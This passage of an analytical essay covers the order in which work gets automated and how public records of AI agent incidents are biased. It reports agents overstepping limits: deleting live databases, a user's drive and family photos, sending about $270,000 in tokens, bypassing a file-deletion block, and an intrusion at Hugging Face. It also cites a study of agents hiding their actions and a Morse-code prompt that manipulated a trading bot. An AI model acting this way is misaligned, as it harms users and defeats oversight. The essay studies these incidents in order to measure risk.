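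Civil safety rules also apply less to armed forces. For example, the IMO's code for autonomous ships exempts warships. When a weapon hits the wrong target, the victims often have no practical way to claim compensation, so the operator's expected accident cost leaves out much of the harm. The adoption condition therefore predicts early military use whether or not that use is safe.

### Pethe's four conditions

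Pethe argues that four conditions, rather than the abilities of AI, limit the spread of autonomous machines: the operating environment, liability, unit economics (the profit on each machine or trip) and operating experience. Two of these largely repeat factors already discussed. The operating environment combines control of the site with the difficulty of the task, and unit economics is another name for the adoption condition.

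Liability also affects the order. A mining company often owns the trucks and the site, and workplace law already makes it responsible for accidents there. On farms, the manufacturer, the software supplier and the farmer share responsibility, while on public roads courts are still deciding who is responsible case by case. Unclear liability makes it hard for a firm to estimate what accidents will cost it, and a cautious firm may assume a high figure. This helps explain why British banks hesitate over payments made by AI agents.

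Yet liability poorly predicts how far a technology spreads. Pethe considers liability clearer on farms than on roads, but robotaxis have become far more common than driverless tractors. Experience is partly a result of adoption. Caterpillar has 13 years of experience with driverless trucks because mines bought them early. Experience lowers supervision and accident costs, which may keep an early niche ahead, but it can't explain why that niche was first.

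Security patrols are a small additional test of this explanation. Pethe reports that Asylon, which pairs drones with four-legged robots, had completed more than 250,000 patrols by 2025. Fenced sites and repetitive routes fit the explanation, and a robot that misses an intruder seldom injures anyone. However, the figure comes from Asylon itself and is little help in estimating how much of the work guards still do.

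### Robotaxis and better software

Robotaxis are further along than infrastructure and task structure would predict. They drive among pedestrians and cyclists, on streets their operators don't control, which would put them near the end of the order. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has completed about 20 million rides and driven close to 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is roughly 450 times as far as Aurora's trucks, which drive on simpler roads and mostly still carry an observer.

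The adoption condition explains part of the difference. A taxi driver serves only a few passengers at a time, so wages probably make up a larger share of the cost than in trucking. Hundreds of cars in one city can share the same maps, depots and remote assistants, and a stranded car is a short drive from a mechanic. A car is also much lighter than a loaded truck and usually slower, so a crash tends to do less damage. But Pethe describes the profit on each ride as still unsettled, so investors may be funding growth that fares don't yet support.

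None of these advantages is new. Taxi drivers' wages and crowded cities favoured driverless taxis just as much ten years ago, when Elon Musk predicted that Tesla's cars would be fully autonomous by 2017 and General Motors promised cars without steering wheels by 2019. The biggest change since then is that the software drives better. The reinsurance company Swiss Re found no injury claims in 3.8 million driverless Waymo miles, where human drivers would have caused about four. If Waymo had been only as safe as those drivers, it would have had about a 1.5 percent chance of no claims over that distance.

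Better capability can therefore change the order in which work is automated. It makes automation possible where the saving is large and the task was previously too hard, but it does much less where something else is holding automation back. American metros have had the technology to run driverless trains for decades, yet robotaxis overtook them within a few years.

How much an operator controls the surroundings still matters after work has been automated. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stalled at intersections, where they blocked main roads. A mining company running driverless trucks would own the backup generator on its site, so it would depend less on the public power supply.

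### Too few cases for a firm conclusion

Even if each of the three factors could only be high or low, they would form eight combinations, too many for seven niches to cover. Explaining the exceptions also required adding weak competition, union resistance, steady demand, danger and liability. With that many factors, someone who already knows the outcome can explain almost any order. For example, they could say driverless trucks arrived early because highways are simple, or late because highways are public.

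Comparisons within one company or industry suffer less from this problem because fewer things vary. Comparing Kodiak's operations on private and public roads therefore gives better evidence than ranking all seven niches. Testing predictions would be better still. For example, if unmanned cargo ships became common on long ocean routes while crews remained cheap and highway trucks still had drivers, the case that labour cost share explains the order would be much weaker.

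### Which factors carry over to software agents

The explanation from task structure applies to software agents almost unchanged, because quick checks and easy corrections matter as much for code as for tillage. Labour cost matters too, but automation is justified at much lower wages because there are no sensors or backup brakes to buy. An agent can even be worth running on jobs so small that nobody would have paid a person to do them.

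Fixed costs change the most between trucks and agents. The hypothetical mine needed at least five trucks to pay for its site system, whereas a developer can copy an agent for thousands of customers at almost no extra cost. Each customer still has to connect the agent to its own records and decide what the agent may do, so a small firm with untidy records may wait to adopt one, much as a small mine waits to automate its trucks.

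A better general-purpose model can improve coding, research and customer service on the day of its release, whereas a better driving system for mine trucks does nothing for a container crane. The gap between early and late niches may therefore be much shorter for agents than the decade or more between automating driving in mines and on highways. But the ease of copying software does not in itself reduce supervision costs, expected losses, regulatory burdens or workers' resistance.

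## Where incidents are recorded, and where harm is likely

If incidents rise with use, most early ones involving AI agents should come from software work, where agents are used most. Public records can only partly test this, because they draw on news stories, social media posts and companies' own disclosures, and rarely include how much work the agents did. An area of work with few recorded incidents may be safe, rarely automated or poorly monitored.

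### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the press, and gives each event a number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 109 events added to the database from February to April 2026, and a later roundup with the same title (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 added from May to July.

| Kind of incident | February–April | May–July |
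|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence | 16 | 25 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Agents in software workflows, and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Errors in legal, press and policy documents | 10 | 19 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 |
| Physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Policing and other public decisions | 7 | 8 |
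| Gambling, profiling, jobs and pricing | 3 | 5 |

Most of these cases involve a person misusing AI, such as a scammer faking a celebrity's face, rather than a system acting alone. Only seven of the 12 cases in the February–April agents row concerned agents in software workflows. The other five were cybersecurity cases, which Atherton at first listed separately. Even the physical category includes a city bus that a navigation system sent to a low bridge, injuring seven people.

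All seven agent cases involved code, files or cloud systems, as we would expect from the order of adoption. Three were the Kiro, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions. In another, an agent organising a desktop allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs. The next batch was more varied. In May 2026 someone reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens, and Meta's support bot reportedly helped attackers take over prominent Instagram accounts.

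The database was also growing faster than in August to October 2025, when Atherton (2025) counted 101 additions. By late September 2026 the incident numbers had reached at least 1697, 79 more than at the end of July. But Atherton warns against treating the clusters as frequencies. After noticing manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through local news and added many older cases. The US Navy towing accident of June 2025 entered the database about a year later.

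At least nine of the 18 physical cases from May to July involved robotaxis, which drive on busy streets where bystanders can film them. A near miss on a closed mine road, by contrast, usually becomes public only if a regulator publishes it.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the database's reports by cause, type and severity, so the project has the same gaps as the database. In a pilot with ten incidents, two expert reviewers scored only 0.31 for agreement on severity, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models did at least as well, but the experts agreed too little for that result to make the severity ratings dependable.

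The OECD runs a much larger monitor, which gathers events automatically from the news and lists about 19,290 incidents and hazards. Incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news there, but that share would also fall if stories about investment or new products surged.

### Agents' misbehaviour on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for cases that seldom reach the news. They searched the social network X for posts about AI misbehaviour that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, then used a language model to narrow these to 183,420 that were possibly relevant.

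Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these posts from 0 to 9 on how strongly they suggested that an AI system had worked against its user's intentions or hidden what it was doing. The researchers merged duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5, which left 698 incidents. In a check on 52 posts, Claude's scores matched the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers matched each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored only 5, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility.

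Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts on the subject rose 1.7-fold, so more discussion explains only part of the increase. Wider use could explain the rest, as it could for Cyera's count. In Stein's figures, downloads of agent tools grew 175-fold over 13 months, an average pace that would produce about a 4.9-fold increase in four months. But downloads are only a rough guide to use, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues also list more capable models and changes in reporting as possible causes.

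The project became the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June. According to DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), the total reached 1,664 by 9 August, and incidents averaged a record 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August.

The 306 incidents in July average 9.9 a day, about the same as the 10 a day in the last month of the original study, although The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents the July figure as a sharp rise. Unless the observatory changed its method, the count fell by about half after the original study and then recovered by July. The Hugging Face intrusion also became public that month, which may have made people more willing to post about misbehaving agents.

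Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm was small or easy to repair, with some exceptions. In one case, a user asked an agent for a small amount of cryptocurrency and it sent tokens worth about $270,000. In another, Google's Antigravity coding tool deleted everything on a user's drive when asked to clear a cache.

Using X as a source of incidents favours software cases. Many of its users work in technology, and a programmer can take a screenshot of an agent's mistake as it happens. A bank customer who loses money to a faulty agent may never see what it did, and the bank's staff may not be free to publish it. X would therefore probably contain more reports of coding incidents than of payment incidents, even if both kinds of agent made the same number of mistakes.

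### How incidents drop out of the records

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harmful event and a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If 80 percent of incidents pass each filter, 26 percent enter the database (0.8⁶). If 60 percent pass each one, fewer than 5 percent do. Modest differences between niches at each filter can therefore lead to large differences in the number of recorded incidents.

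News coverage favours dramatic, novel harm to people who speak English and are willing to talk to reporters. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with company filings to the American market regulator, warns that incident databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. OpenAI accounts for more of the incidents than any other company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent. That could reflect OpenAI's fame and huge number of users as much as its safety.

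Coverage may also fade as failures become routine. The deletion of a live database made headlines in 2025, but similar deletions may not once they are common. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention brings in more reports while use is growing, but suggests that this effect is probably much weaker than the decline in coverage of routine failures.

Company disclosures have a different bias, because a company that searches its logs and publishes the results looks worse than one that doesn't. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) takes the largest share of its 487 records from a single research site and warns that its counts reflect who publishes. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a September policy change that came with six disclosures. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two that it had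 rated "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A chart of incidents by publication date would show a surge in the autumn, even though some of them happened much earlier.

The disclosed cases are a small part of what developers have found. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, most with no known harm outside the companies. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some designed to provoke misbehaviour, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes. If databases recorded each episode separately, AI research would appear far more dangerous than any other niche. But databases could also count the whole Hugging Face intrusion, which involved thousands of actions, as one incident.

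Legal duties also affect the records, because an industry that must report incidents will appear more dangerous than one that need not. American regulators already require reports of certain crashes of automated road vehicles, and the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. Linford (2026) reports in *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* that the EU's AI Office sent its first enforcement requests under the Act in October 2026, to OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions.

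The most serious gap is the lack of usage totals. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes treating incidents as epidemiologists treat cases of a disease. Analysts would divide incident counts by exposure, correct for late reports and use search trends to adjust for bursts of public attention. For agents, exposure could mean hours worked or actions taken, which providers could count but rarely publish by niche. *The Agent Incident Registry* also lacks adequate information on financial losses and whether anyone could undo the action.

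### Counting incidents and counting losses

An example with invented figures shows how far these gaps can mislead. One group of agents writes software and another makes payments.

| | Software agents | Payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in a year | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 hours | 5 | 10 |
| Incidents | 50 | 5 |
| Average loss | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Total loss | $0.5 million | $5 million |
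| Share of incidents reported | 40% | 80% |
| Incidents in the records | 20 | 4 |

The records contain five times as many software incidents as payment incidents, but payment agents cause ten times the total loss. The expected loss per hour worked is $100 for payment agents, 200 times the 50 cents for software agents.

The number of recorded incidents can rise because people report more of them, even if the work is no more dangerous. For example, if the number of software incidents stayed at 50 while the share reported rose from 40 to 80 percent, the number recorded would rise from 20 to 40.

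A small niche can also look safe by luck. Suppose payment agents worked only 5,000 hours a year. They would cause half an incident a year on average, with an expected annual loss of $0.5 million, as much as all the software agents together. Yet if incidents happened independently, there would be a 61 percent chance (e^−0.5) of a year without any.

### Predictions for number, rate and severity

Since number, rate and severity can move in different directions, each needs its own prediction.

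Through 2027, agents that work on code, files and servers will probably cause more incidents than agents in payments or customer service, because more agent activity takes place in software. The prediction should count only incidents above a minimum loss, say $1,000, to exclude minor errors such as a wrong answer about a parcel. It would be wrong if insurers' claims or providers' logs, collected in the same way for each niche, showed more incidents in another niche while software still accounted for the most agent activity. More news stories about payment failures would not refute it.

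The rate of uncaught harmful errors probably depends mainly on how easily someone can check the work. Agents confined to a code repository with automatic tests are likely to cause less harm per million actions than agents with unrestricted access to a browser or a whole computer. Logs showing equal or higher rates of harm for the confined agents would refute this, if both groups used the same model on jobs of similar length.

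Average accuracy is not enough for that comparison. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are among the researchers who propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Suppose two agents each complete 95 percent of their jobs. If one always fails on the same kind of job, its owner can give those jobs to a person, but if the other fails at random, somebody has to check every job it does.

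Incidents will probably be most severe where agents can take large actions that cannot be undone, as in payments, trading and AI companies' internal work. Payment agents should cause a higher average loss than coding agents, and insurance claims could refute this prediction. Testing it would require many claims because rare disasters can dominate an average. If 99 losses in 100 cost $1,000 and the other costs $10 million, the true average is about $101,000. A sample of 20 losses has an 82 percent chance of including no $10 million loss, which would make its average $1,000. It takes about 300 losses to bring that chance below 5 percent.

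Driverless trucks are likely to kill more people per hour of operation on highways than in mines, even though far more of them work in mines. A lower death rate on highways would be evidence against this prediction, once both fleets have worked enough hours to compare.

The adoption order does not help predict harm from uses that save no labour. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that AI companions, and cases in which chatbots reinforced delusions, surprised most observers. Comparing wages with equipment costs would not have predicted any of the 20 cases in the AI Incident Database's chatbot groups for February to July 2026.

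### Whether danger slows adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more reassuring prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages, and argue that adoption is slow where errors are dangerous. They had examined about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as tools for estimating the risk of crime or child abuse. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

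Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to remain the norm for dangerous tasks, partly because complex systems can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Driverless cars took over two decades of gradual testing because developers couldn't let them learn from unlimited crashes. Regulation also slows adoption.

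Regulated finance fits the argument. British firms, for example, use agents more in customer service than in payments. Payment tools have grown rapidly, but this is weak evidence against the argument because agent tools of all kinds grew about as fast.

General computer access is a more serious problem for the argument. Stein found that developers increasingly download tools that let agents control browsers and whole computers. A company might approve such an agent to fill in forms, but the same browser can open a bank account or a hospital record, so the agent can reach dangerous work without anyone deciding to adopt AI for it. Similarly, the person whose photographs disappeared had only wanted the agent to tidy a desktop.

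Shared models weaken the argument in another way. A company may spend a year deciding to use an agent, but its supplier can update the model in a day. Suppose 20,000 companies each run 50 jobs a day, and an update introduces an error that causes harm in one job in 1,000. The update would cause 1,000 incidents on the first day, even though no company had adopted anything new. A supplier could reduce this risk by releasing the update to a few customers first, and could withdraw it from everyone just as quickly.

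AI developers are the clearest exception. They automated their own work early, even though a serious error there could affect millions of users. Danger delays adoption mostly when the company expects to bear the loss or a regulator can stop it, and neither pressure was strong inside AI companies. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that competition is pushing AI into use too fast.

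Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their argument about slow adoption to criminals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The many scams in the AI Incident Database are therefore consistent with slow adoption in hospitals and banks. Their preferred remedy is resilience, the ability of systems to withstand harm and recover from it. Backups that an agent can't delete are a simple example.

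### Small incidents as warnings

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare minor cases of agents ignoring instructions to near misses in aviation, which can reveal a problem before anyone dies. The comparison is strongest where the harm depends on what an agent has access to. An agent that bypasses a block on deleting files may waste an afternoon of its user's time, but the same behaviour in a power company's control system could cut off a city's electricity.

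The database deletions show that companies can fail to act on an accurate warning. Replit changed its product after the July 2025 case, but agents at three other companies deleted live systems over the next nine months. Each company fixed its own weakness, but the others learned little from it.

But counts of minor incidents are a poor guide to serious harm. At Jimblebar, driverless trucks had nearly as many incidents per hour as manual ones but far fewer injuries. If agents made fewer mistakes but gained access to larger accounts, incidents could fall while serious harm rose. A sudden loss across a whole market might also happen without smaller incidents to learn from first. After the 2010 "Flash Crash" in American shares, regulators introduced new limits on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a good example of regulation, but the limits came too late to prevent that crash.

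People also disagree about how to interpret incidents. Mills reports that some OpenAI staff considered the Hugging Face intrusion a one-off, while other executives and researchers doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the more severe cases in their collection were hard to attribute to deliberate deception, since an agent that misunderstood its instructions might have done the same. The cause affects the remedy, because clearer instructions may prevent a misunderstanding but won't stop an agent that knowingly ignores them.

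The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* proposes five levels of severity for losses of control over AI, to help policymakers decide when to intervene. To use such a scale, they need prompt information about incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that entries in incident databases can lag by months, and argue that public posts could provide signals within minutes.

The best early evidence would probably come from harmful actions that safeguards blocked. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting these records from the organisations that run the systems, as aviation does through confidential reports. If a bank's agents attempted 200 wrong transfers a year and its limits stopped 99 percent of them, the bank would have about two losses to study but 198 blocked attempts. If the attempts doubled, the bank would see the increase in its records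 within weeks and could restrict the agents' permissions, while a database built from news stories might still contain nothing.
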